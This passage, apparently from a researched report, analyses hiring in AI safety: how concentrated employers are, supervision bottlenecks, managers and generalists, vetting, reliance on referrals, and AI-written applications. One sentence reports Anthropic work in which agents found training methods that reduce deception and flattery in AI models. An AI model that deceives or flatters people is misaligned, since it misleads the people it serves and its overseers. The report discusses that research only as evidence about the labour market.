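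Habryka and Kidd were partly measuring different things. Kidd accepted that more mentors now want people who can run experiments and care less about knowledge of AI strategy, and he saw this as an advantage. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had slipped a little and fewer people stood out, but that the fourth had more very weak participants. This suggests that Habryka and Kidd would give very different estimates of how many capable people employers turn away, because they would not count the same people as capable, but it doesn't settle the actual number.

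Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors for MATS, objected to encouraging inexperienced founders. He argued that founders constantly have to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked whether Apollo had started with one, Kidd named its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it was founded. Another commenter could find no earlier AI safety experience in the officer's career. If that is right, Apollo, which had about 19 technical staff by 2025, may be an exception to Nanda's rule.

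Kidd also pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first took him on. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organisations but thought that advocacy or training groups might not need such leaders. Job advertisements give this some support, since only 8.6 per cent of 349 leadership posts on the 80,000 Hours board listed research as a main skill. But most of those posts were at existing organisations, where someone else may have set the research plan.

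New organisations can also do harm with little money. Habryka expects many young founders to end up making training tasks for AI models and selling them to large AI companies, which would mostly make the models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow.

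Incubators try to make founding easier by helping people find a co-founder, advice and early money. Before its pilot, the incubator Catalyze Impact hoped that at least 30 per cent of its organisations would each raise more than $1 million within a year, according to its *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*. Eleven organisations took part in London in the winter of 2024/25, so at least four would have to raise that much to meet the target. Catalyze Impact reported that some had already received initial funding, which is easier to achieve than raising $1 million.

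Another incubator, Halcyon Futures, helped launch Goodfire and Transluce, which both study what happens inside AI models. By September 2025 the two had about 44 technical staff, 7 per cent of the total in the headcount, although either might have started without Halcyon. When Kidd listed seven organisations that Halcyon had helped, Habryka was excited about two, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the others.

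Founders can now find practical help more easily. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (2026) reports that AISafety.com, a directory of resources, added a page for founders at Kidd's suggestion. *AI safety and entrepreneurship* lists fiscal sponsors, which are established organisations that can receive grants for a group with no legal entity of its own.

### How concentrated the employers are

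A handful of funders dominate grants by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but the result is very different for employers, using each employer's share of staff instead of each funder's share of money. The 2025 headcount has 70 entries for technical work. Excluding three organisations that have closed and a duplicate entry for Apart Research leaves 66 employers with 614 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

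| Employer | FTEs | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8.1% | 66 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 6.5% | 42 |
| Apart Research | 40 | 6.5% | 42 |
| METR | 31 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Goodfire | 29 | 4.7% | 22 |
| 60 others, squared one by one | 394 | 64.2% | 109 |
| Total | 614 | 100% | about 330 |

An index of 330 is equivalent to 30 employers of equal size. The 45 non-technical organisations on the same researcher's list have an index of about 400. Both figures are far below the antitrust threshold of 1,800, so on this measure applicants appear to have plenty of choice.

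The index understates concentration because many of these employers share a funder. Roughly 275 of the 614 FTEs are at nonprofits that rely mainly on grants and donations. If one funder controlled the funding for all those jobs, it would in effect be a single employer with a 45 per cent share, and the index would be about 2,200. The true figure is lower, since some of the nonprofits have other main funders. Still, one funder's decision can change an employer's size. In 2026 Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

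The headcount also seems to miss many people at AI companies. It puts technical safety staff at 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta. If Anthropic had 200 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 100 each, the index would rise to about 800. That is still low, but those three companies would employ 43 per cent of the technical field.

The index also does not account for how rarely such small employers hire. The average employer in the table has about nine technical staff, and at 21 per cent growth it would add about two posts a year across all types of technical work.

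### Which employers advertise, and for whom

Three years of postings on the 80,000 Hours job board show more directly where the openings are. The table shows in how many postings employers asked for each skill, and one posting can appear in more than one row.

| Skill | AI companies (645 postings) | Nonprofits (440) | Public bodies (386) | Universities (229) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 239 (37%) | 205 (47%) | 186 (48%) | 196 (86%) |
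| Policy | 90 (14%) | 131 (30%) | 212 (55%) | 51 (22%) |
| Research and software engineering | 111 (17%) | 43 (10%) | 60 (16%) | 23 (10%) |

Employers are much scarcer for applicants with some skills than with others. AI companies alone had 314 postings for people with a background in information security. Nonprofits listed outreach in about a fifth of their postings, but it was not among the main requests from the other three groups. The whole board had only 44 postings for lawyers and 43 for finance specialists.

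People who can both do research and write software are probably closest to the ones the Apollo founder had in mind. The whole board had 362 postings for them, or about 120 a year. AI companies posted more than twice as many of these jobs as nonprofits did, and the UK AI Security Institute posted 45 of the 60 from public bodies. The 53 nonprofits together posted about 14 a year, while a single MATS cohort in 2025 had roughly 100 fellows. Even if every nonprofit posting had led to two hires, nonprofits would have filled fewer than 30 of these jobs a year.

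## The view that experienced people, not posts or money, are scarce

Some people who run AI safety organisations say they can raise money and have plenty of applicants, but have too few experienced staff to train newcomers. A nonprofit with a grant for three junior researchers, for example, still needs someone to supervise them.

MATS made the fullest case for this view after its 23 interviews in late 2025. John Teichman, who conducted them, reported that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, and that an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior staff. Employers therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision and can choose their own research questions from the start. They turn away promising juniors even when they could afford to pay them. They also rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust, because a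 bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare.

Teichman called his report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", so it doesn't show how many of the 23 interviewees held this view. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. It also depends on donations, and the report ends by asking for them. Still, a programme that trains juniors has little to gain from saying that employers can't absorb them, which makes the main finding more believable. The recommendations, such as standard evaluations that mentors would write for departing fellows, are more in MATS's interest than that finding is.

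A few of the larger organisations didn't fit the pattern. They clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount left them short of posts.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS had run a similar study in the winter and spring of 2024. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 interviews and sorted researchers into three types, which Teichman reused. The table compares what employers wanted in the two studies.

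| Type | Main strength | Demand in early 2024 | Outlook in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly within an established line of research | High at most organisations | Still in demand, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Links theory to experiments and opens new lines of research | Low | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
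| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates well | High at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

In their 2024 study, yams and colleagues first set out to check the claim that AI safety's main shortage is of research leaders. They found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed people skills more than research vision. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money. Their founders usually had more than enough ideas, and one interviewee complained that the field had plenty of people with big ideas that weren't very good. The need for managers became strong at around 20 staff.

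Most technical organisations in the 2025 headcount had ten or fewer staff. If the 2024 pattern still holds, most employers are too small to have this problem, although the six largest employed over a third of the technical staff.

The forecasts deserve less weight than the descriptions. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about what the field would need later. When a reader asked how well that study had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but he thought it had been roughly right. Demand for connectors was low, then less than two years later it was expected to rise, and becoming a good connector can take years. Someone who started training as one because of the 2025 forecast would be taking a considerable risk.

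### How limited supervision slows growth

A shortage of supervisors could hold back a whole field, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field has 100 supervisors, each able to take two juniors. It has room for 200 juniors however much money donors offer, unless the money attracts more supervisors. Suppose also that 30 per cent of juniors become supervisors after four years, the rest leave, and no supervisor ever leaves. If the juniors' start dates are evenly spread, 50 of them complete their four years in the first year and 15 of those become supervisors. The field then has 115 supervisors and room for 230 juniors, 15 per cent more than before.

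Over longer periods growth is a little slower, because each year's new supervisors were hired four years earlier, when the field was smaller. Capacity grows by a factor of 1 + (2 × 0.3) = 1.6 every four years, or about 12.5 per cent a year. The table shows how this rate changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.5% |
| Each senior supervises three juniors | 17.4% |
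| Juniors become supervisors after three years | 17.0% |
| Half of juniors become supervisors | 18.9% |
| Each senior supervises only one junior | 6.8% |

The number of technical staff in AI safety actually grew by about 21 per cent a year, faster than in any row of the table. The field may have promoted people sooner than the example assumes, or given each supervisor more juniors. It may also have recruited experienced people from elsewhere, which the example leaves out. Ten outside managers who could each supervise two juniors would make room for 20 more without the four-year wait.

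### Managers and heads of operations

A research manager helps researchers plan and finish their projects without doing the research. MATS, which was recruiting more of them, describes them as amplifiers who guide, coordinate and support its fellows. On some fellowships, one research manager looks after about five groups, each with a mentor and three or four trainees. The manager takes over scheduling, planning and much of the pastoral work, so a mentor can probably handle more trainees. In the example, that would be like moving from two juniors per senior to three.

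80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, calls research management "a substantial bottleneck". The job takes management experience, good people skills and some knowledge of safety research, and most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. The article adds that a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. It also reports a lack of executives. Someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could be very useful to a leading safety organisation even without much experience of AI.

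Senior operations staff seem just as hard to find. One reviewer of the field's hiring needs, who interviewed five senior operations professionals in 2026, singled out heads of operations and chiefs of staff. An organisation without a head of operations may be unable to run the hiring rounds for its other posts. Employers want experienced people who are committed to reducing AI risk, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people without that commitment.

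In April 2026 *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* gave rough figures for the shortage. Many organisations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research post. For a post outside research, they may get hundreds of applications but find that only zero to five people meet the core requirements of general competence, strong commitment and good knowledge of the field. These figures come from the writers' own experience and from unnamed organisations they know. The article also launched the Generator Residency, a training programme for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation.

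If dozens of qualified people apply for each research post, the field can't have a general shortage of researchers. The figures fit Teichman's account only if most of those applicants would need supervision. For generalists, whether there is a shortage depends largely on how strictly employers require knowledge of AI safety. The article argues that finance, legal and personnel staff can come from outside the field, but that programme managers need to understand it well enough to spot good opportunities.

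People who run AI safety organisations disagree about whether experienced professionals need a background in the field. In a small set of interviews in 2026, several said that an experienced professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs within weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in AI safety, who soon made it much more efficient. Another interviewee thought that even a strong project manager would struggle to manage research without knowing the subject. In practice, the organisations mostly hired from inside the field, and at some of them researchers had moved into management out of a sense of duty.

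The head of a career bootcamp was surprised to read that experienced generalists were scarce, because the bootcamp had relatively many accomplished professionals who wanted this kind of work. The 2024 MATS study had also found that people with management skills were plentiful outside the field and that safety organisations often hired them successfully, but that too few were entering it. So experienced managers may be much scarcer among the people employers consider than among those who would take the job.

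In governance, employers most wanted people who knew policy and had worked in government. Teichman's interviewees said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made. People learn most of this by working in government, so the field can hire some of its senior policy staff from there instead of training them all itself.

### What the 2026 Summit agreed on

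Leaders in the field met in February 2026 at the Summit on Existential Security, an event about risks that could end or permanently cripple humanity. In their summary of attendees' memos, the organisers reported broad agreement that talent, not funding, is the main constraint on AI safety, meaning that more talent would add more to the work than more money would. They didn't say how many memos took this position.

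The organisers also published survey answers from 59 attendees on the level of risk, the timing of advanced AI and which problems deserved more resources. The survey didn't ask whether people or money were scarcer, so it isn't evidence that these 59 leaders endorsed the claim about talent. One result does suggest what kind of talent they had in mind. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy came near the top. One respondent wrote that attracting experienced people who could start and lead organisations mattered much more than attracting juniors.

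A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them prominent memos to read and then presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that there was some selection but said that attendees' votes soon decided which memos got the most attention. The exchange was about which risks to prioritise, but the objection applies equally to the memos about talent. People who lead organisations are also more likely to notice the posts they can't fill than the capable applicants who can't find a post.

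### How AI agents change the demand for juniors

AI systems that write code and run experiments may be making this problem worse. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of these tools than junior ones. A senior engineer notices badly designed code and has the AI fix it, while a junior often accepts code that somebody later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They expected to need more people with research taste, meaning good judgement about which questions to pursue and how large a project should be.

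The best evidence on how AI affects junior hiring comes from ordinary software companies. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. Firms could most easily adopt GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, during a scheduled contract review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms with early and late reviews without the results being skewed by how keen each firm was on AI.

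Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29 per cent within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. The firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but these hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have an advanced degree. Departures did not rise. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The data end in June 2025, before companies widely used agents that can complete whole tasks, so the effect could be quite different now.

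More recent payroll data show a similar gap between young and experienced workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that by June 2026, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. A year earlier it was 15 per cent lower. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment fell among young people in jobs that depend on textbook knowledge, and rose among experienced people in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Research taste is also gained through practice. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't prove AI is the cause, and the gap shrinks when they account for education.

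Some evidence points the other way. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports Iscenko and Millet's finding that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in AI-exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. In South Korea, entry-level posts made up only 4.4 per cent of advertisements in information technology, but *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) warns that it is hard to tell how much of the decline in junior hiring is due to AI. Willison (2026) quotes an account of a retreat whose participants thought juniors were more worth hiring than ever, because AI tools help them become productive sooner. If so, juniors would need less of a senior's time, and each senior could supervise more of them.

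None of these studies covers AI safety organisations. Only about 6 per cent of the open roles in the June 2026 snapshot suited people early in their careers, but there is no earlier snapshot to compare it with, so AI may not be the reason the share is low.

AI agents may also come to do some of the work that now requires experience. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced problems such as deception and flattery in AI models. Their best method did better than experienced researchers' ideas and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But Anthropic had chosen the problem and the measure of success, and those choices are a large part of a senior researcher's job.

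Agents seem weaker at choosing what to work on. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, warns that they tend to pick the same projects, although he and his colleagues had found that a short set of instructions could prevent this. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Simple habbits to reduce AI risk*, finds agents most useful for carrying out highly technical work, but says that agents left to explore on their own sometimes found things that ended up in his published papers. If agents learn to choose good projects, research taste will become less scarce, and the field may need experienced people mainly to manage staff and deal with governments.

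### Whether the shortage is a cause or an effect

A director who is "short of talent" may be offering too little pay, or may have good applicants but nobody free to supervise them. Some directors could fill a post now but would rather wait for someone better. It is hard to tell these cases apart from the MATS interviews, which don't report what salaries employers offered or how good the rejected applicants were.

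A shortage of experienced people is also hard to separate from a shortage of money. If each post costs $200,000 a year, employing a new senior and the two juniors they can supervise costs $600,000 a year. An organisation with only $200,000 can hire the senior but neither junior, so it then lacks money. A large organisation with cash but no free managers lacks experienced people instead. The Summit's conclusion may be right for the organisations its attendees run but not for a group of five people waiting for a grant.

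Senior people are scarce today partly because the field used to offer so few jobs. The 2022 headcount found only about 400 people. Nearly everyone who now has four years' experience in AI safety must have been among them, or at an organisation or university group that the count missed. Higher salaries can't quickly increase the number of people with that experience, although employers can recruit people who gained theirs in other fields.

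If employers respond to the shortage by hiring fewer juniors, they prolong it. In the invented example, the number of supervisors after eight years is about 2.6 times its starting level with two juniors per senior, but only 1.7 times with one. Yet each employer has good reasons to avoid juniors, because it pays for their training and another organisation may hire them just as they become able to supervise. An employer with a one-year grant has even less reason to train someone who might be ready in four years.

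Generalists face a similar trap. Organisations won't give important operational jobs to juniors who have never done one, and juniors have few other places to prove themselves. According to the April article, about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train around 300.

Some newer programmes recruit experienced people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals that came out of the Generator Residency, and a paid placement of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders. Participants who go on to manage teams at safety organisations could make room for juniors much sooner than promotion from within would. A security expert who takes a specialist post and supervises nobody would fill one vacancy without easing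 the shortage of supervisors.

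## The view that employers cannot tell which applicants are good

A field could have money, open posts and capable people and still fail to match them, because nobody can tell in time who the capable people are. This argument dates back to 2019 in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff.

In 2019, members of the movement were arguing about how hard it was to get a job in it. Kulveit (2019), in *What to do with people?*, discussed a remark by the grantmaker Nick Beckstead that the movement had no way to use large numbers of people. Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, replied that the shortage was in vetting, the capacity to check whether a person or project is any good. He estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly have hired these people, and he knew at least five of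 the founders. But grantmakers had no time to assess such organisations, so they held back or funded established ones that needed the money less.

Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. After interviewing and rejecting a new organisation, one grantmaker explained that it lacked the expertise to judge such projects and so relied more on references. Another organisation approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision and admitted that it couldn't review the application properly. Alfrink accepted that high standards probably explained some rejections too. He first published the argument anonymously because he was associated with projects that might want money from the people he was criticising.

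Grantmakers who replied only partly agreed. One, who ran a fund for projects that build up the movement, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and that each further grant took more work to check the plan, advise an inexperienced team or find a project at all. Someone else thought senior experts' time was scarcest, since grantmakers have to consult them about unfamiliar work, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than expected. Another reader objected that venture capitalists manage without being leading experts, largely by judging the founders.

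Arnold (2019), in *Dealing with Network Constraints (My Model of EA Careers)*, emphasised who knows whom. A new organisation often lacks the money and time for a long hiring round, so people start working with those they already know. Arnold had joined the team behind the forum LessWrong when it had two members, both of whom knew what he could do. He guessed that his colleagues were between the 60th and 90th percentiles in general competence. If that was typical, a newcomer had more to gain from meeting people than from becoming exceptional. But he also thought the team hired only one or two people a year, so connections could not have helped very many people get jobs there.

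### From grants to jobs

*How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) applied the vetting argument to AI safety. A grantmaker who has only an hour with each applicant relies on credentials, past work and the opinions of respected experts. A new organisation needs all of these before its first grant, so in practice its founder must already have them. Much stronger vetting might mean talking with an applicant at length every day for a week, or spending four days assessing whether a plan is feasible. Grantmakers can't quickly hire enough people to do this, because new assessors need supervision too.

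One reader thought people understood the problem of AI safety too poorly for the field to grow in the usual ways. Training programmes couldn't just expand, for example, because nobody knew exactly which skills the research required. Spending a lot of money under those conditions would reward people for looking good to funders. Another reader thought a lack of money made this worse, because every rejection tempts applicants to imitate whatever they think funders like. The second reader's point applies more strongly to a job market where hundreds of people apply for each post.

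The 2021 post predicted that research organisations would judge individuals better than grantmakers judge organisations, because they see more of the people they judge. That is true of employees and trainees, but much less true of applicants at the first stage of a hiring round, when a reviewer may have only a few minutes for each person.

### Two studies of hiring in 2026

Two people who were trying to move into AI safety ran two interview studies in 2026. The first covered hiring for operations, management and similar roles. The researchers approached about 20 organisations, and twelve replied. They completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response. The participants were senior staff, mostly at governance organisations and groups that recruit or train people for the field. The researchers used an AI model to help sort the transcripts into themes,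 then checked every theme by hand.

The second study added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who work in recruitment. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in areas such as technology, law and government. Most came forward after reading the first article, which had argued that outsiders have no reliable way in. People who had moved across easily had less reason to get in touch, and the researchers did not separate those who had already found work from those still looking. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding how hiring works than for estimating how often it goes wrong.

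### How employers come to rely on people they know

The process starts with the harm a bad hire can do. Seven of the professionals in the second study described AI safety employers as cautious, and some had heard employers say they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. To see when that makes sense, let B be what an organisation gains from a good hire, C what it loses from a bad one, and p the chance that a candidate would do well. Hiring is better than leaving the post empty only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(B + C). The candidate therefore needs a more than 50 per cent chance of doing well if the harm and the benefit are equal, and more than 75 per cent if the harm is three times the benefit.

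A high C is often reasonable in a small team, where a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. Luke Muehlhauser gave a similar reason in the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Someone asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. He said it sometimes did, but it hired nobody below its bar, partly because managers' time was scarce. Readers found this hard to reconcile with his claim that, without the extra grantmaker, millions of dollars would sit unused for another year. A benefit that large should make an employer more willing to risk a bad hire, unless a bad grantmaker can do as much harm by funding the wrong projects.

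Other industries seem to accept more risk in hiring. Someone who had worked in heavily regulated financial firms said that employers there accepted some bad hires as normal and worried more about unfilled posts.

Employers who want to be 75 per cent sure have very little time to assess each applicant. One organisation in the second study received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reviewers reportedly spend anywhere from 30 seconds on a CV to about five minutes on a candidate. At those speeds, 670 applications would take one person between six and 56 hours. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, an advertisement for a recruiting post at the AI governance organisation, described the problem of finding the best 30 people among 15,000 applications. Reviewing those for five minutes each would take one person about seven months.

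An employer can have many good applicants and still hire nobody. Suppose 630 people apply, of whom 30 would do the job well. After a quick read of the applications, 20 of the good applicants and 60 of the others remain. Of these, 16 of the good applicants and 9 of the others pass a work test.

| Stage | Would do well | Would not | Chance that a given person would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30 | 600 | 5% |
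| After a quick read | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| After a work test | 16 | 9 | 64% |

The employer now has 25 finalists for one post, and 16 of them are good. But the employer cannot tell which 16, so each finalist appears to have only a 64 per cent chance of doing well. An employer who needs 75 per cent will reject them all.

Employers can add stages to become more certain about an applicant. A senior professional in the second study went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than this person would have expected for a higher post in another industry. Another candidate reached the last interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know the earlier work. Good candidates may also take another job before such a long process ends.

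Asking a trusted colleague takes much less effort. Suppose that half of the good finalists in the example have a colleague's recommendation, but only a sixth of the poor ones do. A recommended finalist then has an 84 per cent chance of doing well, which is enough to get the job. For a finalist without a recommendation, the chance falls to 52 per cent, even though half of the good finalists have no recommendation. An employer with no prejudice against outsiders can therefore still prefer insiders, because it has better information about insiders.

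This fits what employers reported. In the first study, four participants named personal connections as their most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* went further and recommended that employers exhaust their professional networks before paying for a full hiring round, because people in those networks had probably done something to deserve their place. One critic of network hiring replied that a wrong hire could cost three to five times as much as a hiring round, and that choosing from a small circle made a wrong hire more likely. The critic would be right if employers hired friends without testing them. If employers test everyone and use references as extra evidence, they mainly lose good people who have no referees.

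### When familiarity stands in for ability

Insiders also have an advantage in interviews. Five people involved in hiring in the second study described questions about values that depended on a candidate's familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events and programmes they had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Such questions can favour a candidate who knows the right words over one who cares more about AI risk. The employers in the first study disagreed about how much commitment mattered. Some put it first, while others thought that applying at the salary on offer was already a sign of commitment.

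Employers have good reasons to ask about applicants' commitment to AI safety and knowledge of the field. Committed employees are less likely to leave for better pay, and some roles require that knowledge. After the 2026 round that Muehlhauser had advertised, Coefficient told unsuccessful applicants that prior exposure to AI safety or a neighbouring field had helped others stand out, as had the quality of their project proposals and their performance on a short assignment. An outsider could do well on the last two without knowing anyone in the field.

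Some outsiders work hard to show commitment. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, described six months in which she treated her paid work as a web designer almost as a side project. She redesigned pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses, attended events and sought careers advice. By June she had promising leads but no contract. Advisers kept telling her to write publicly, which she thought was a poor use of time for someone who wanted to work in an area such as operations.

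Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed with her about writing. He thought candidates should show success in the work they wanted to do, but admitted this was hard for generalists. He also said it was hard to advertise for a "highly skilled generalist". The word "senior" would put off talented young people, and a general description of the skills needed would mostly test applicants' confidence. Requiring people to have done the same job before would exclude too many. He could ask people he trusted for referrals, but then he wouldn't hire from outside his circle.

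Employers that hire mainly from inside the field get few chances to discover whether they are wrong about everyone else. An employer sees how its recruits perform but not how the people it rejected would have done. If it has never hired a former civil servant, it has no evidence of its own about whether government experience predicts success. A public-health professional with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety. Yet many AI governance employers told MATS they wanted government experience. Three organisations in the second study said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know which of their own credentials mattered.

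### Too few posts, or poor judgement?

Employers can reject large numbers of applicants without judging badly. One hiring manager in the second study routinely found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go forward. If there is one post, at least 19 of them will miss out however well the employer chooses. In the discussion of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)*, a reader wrote that employers with 300 to 500 applicants for each position turned away many people about as capable as the one they chose. The reader called this a failure of the job market, but it could equally be a shortage of posts.

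A post that stays empty after a round with several good finalists is much better evidence that an employer is assessing applicants badly. Coefficient's spring round might be an example. Coefficient extended the deadline because too few people had applied, then told rejected applicants that it had received more than 1,500 applications. One applicant took this as proof that the shortage was imaginary, but many of the 1,500 may have applied after the extension, and the total doesn't show how many were good enough. To judge whether Coefficient's bar was too high, one would need to know how many posts it left unfilled and how the people just below the bar would have performed.

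Public complaints of a shortage can also affect who applies. Scott Alexander, who had seen organisations ask urgently for staff and then reject very capable people, said he no longer encouraged his friends to respond to such appeals. If others do the same, fewer strong outsiders will apply, and employers may conclude that few exist.

### Applications written by AI

Cover letters used to help employers identify good applicants, because reading an advertisement closely and answering it well took time, and people who did so tended to be better at the job. AI models can now write a well-tailored letter in seconds.

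Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how language models changed hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire people for short projects. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with customised applications, but afterwards they were not. The researchers then used a model of the market to simulate what happens when employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

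Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters, which only some workers on a large online labour platform could use. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job advertisement more closely than those of workers without it. But the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, and employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. Both studies used data from Freelancer.com, so they are not fully independent, and safety organisations usually have later hiring stages that freelance clients skip. Still, a shift towards work history would hurt people who have not yet worked in AI safety.

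Suppose AI makes weak applications in the invented hiring round look better, so that a quick read lets through a fifth of the unsuitable applicants instead of a tenth. The employer then has to test 140 people instead of 80. After the same test, a finalist's chance of doing well falls from 64 to 47 per cent, which makes a recommendation even more valuable.

Recruiters in the second study had encountered this problem. Some CVs matched the advertisement too closely to be believable, and some applicants couldn't talk about the experience they had listed. Even honest, impressive CVs could be misleading. One organisation found that people with strong records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well.

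Employers have tried several responses. In February 2025, Anthropic's application form asked people not to use AI assistants, so that the company could assess their own writing (Willison, 2025). Applicants had to confirm that they had read and agreed to this, but they could easily break that promise. For its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS ran applicants' answers through a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* examines whether applicants with high scores did worse later in the selection. The summer 2026 cohort was also the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally, instead of leaving each research group to review its own.

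AI could in principle read the applications too. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, reports that staff who run fellowships are usually very sceptical of letting models judge CVs, except sometimes to remove the most obvious mismatches.

### Sharing what employers learn

When ten organisations each assess the same applicant, they do much the same work ten times. The second study gives a rough example in which 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post. That is 2,000 hours in total, of which the person who gets the job spent only four. Even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the applications with no effort from the applicants, the rest would still take 200 hours.

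A shared database could save some of this work. De Santis, in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, describes a service in which an AI system searches more than 16,000 candidates for an employer and a human headhunter refines the list. In one quarter the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations. It has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. That is few compared with the number of searches, though recent searches may still lead to hires. Some of the 40 might have found their jobs anyway. De Santis was recruiting for the team, so she had reason to present it well. Chen (2026), in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety*, went further and proposed a database of everyone in the field, along with a common application for funding.

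The *Talent Constraints* review proposed making more use of applicants who are narrowly rejected. A fellowship could tell them that they had met its standard, and similar programmes could invite them straight to an interview. Many application forms already ask for permission to share details with other employers, so the main obstacle may be that nobody has taken on the work. An employer who received these details would know that an applicant had got through several stages elsewhere, which is far more than they would learn from a cover letter.

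Sharing assessments also carries a risk if employers stop making their own. Suppose any one employer would wrongly reject a good applicant 60 per cent of the time. If five employers judge independently, there is a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one will recognise the applicant's ability. If all five rely on one shared assessment, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Lists of near-misses avoid this risk as long as employers use them only to add candidates. A list of people to avoid would create it, as would a common test that every employer treats as final.

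A participant in the second study suggested learning from the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of skills such as writing and analysing problems. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. The federal government could make its agencies recognise a single test, but no one in AI safety has that authority over employers.

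MATS wants mentors to write standard evaluations, which would draw on weeks of observation. Because every mentor would answer the same questions, the evaluations could be useful even to employers who don't know the mentor. But they would cover only people already accepted to a fellowship, and mentors might soften their criticism because the field is small and they expect to meet the same people again.

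### Short paid trials

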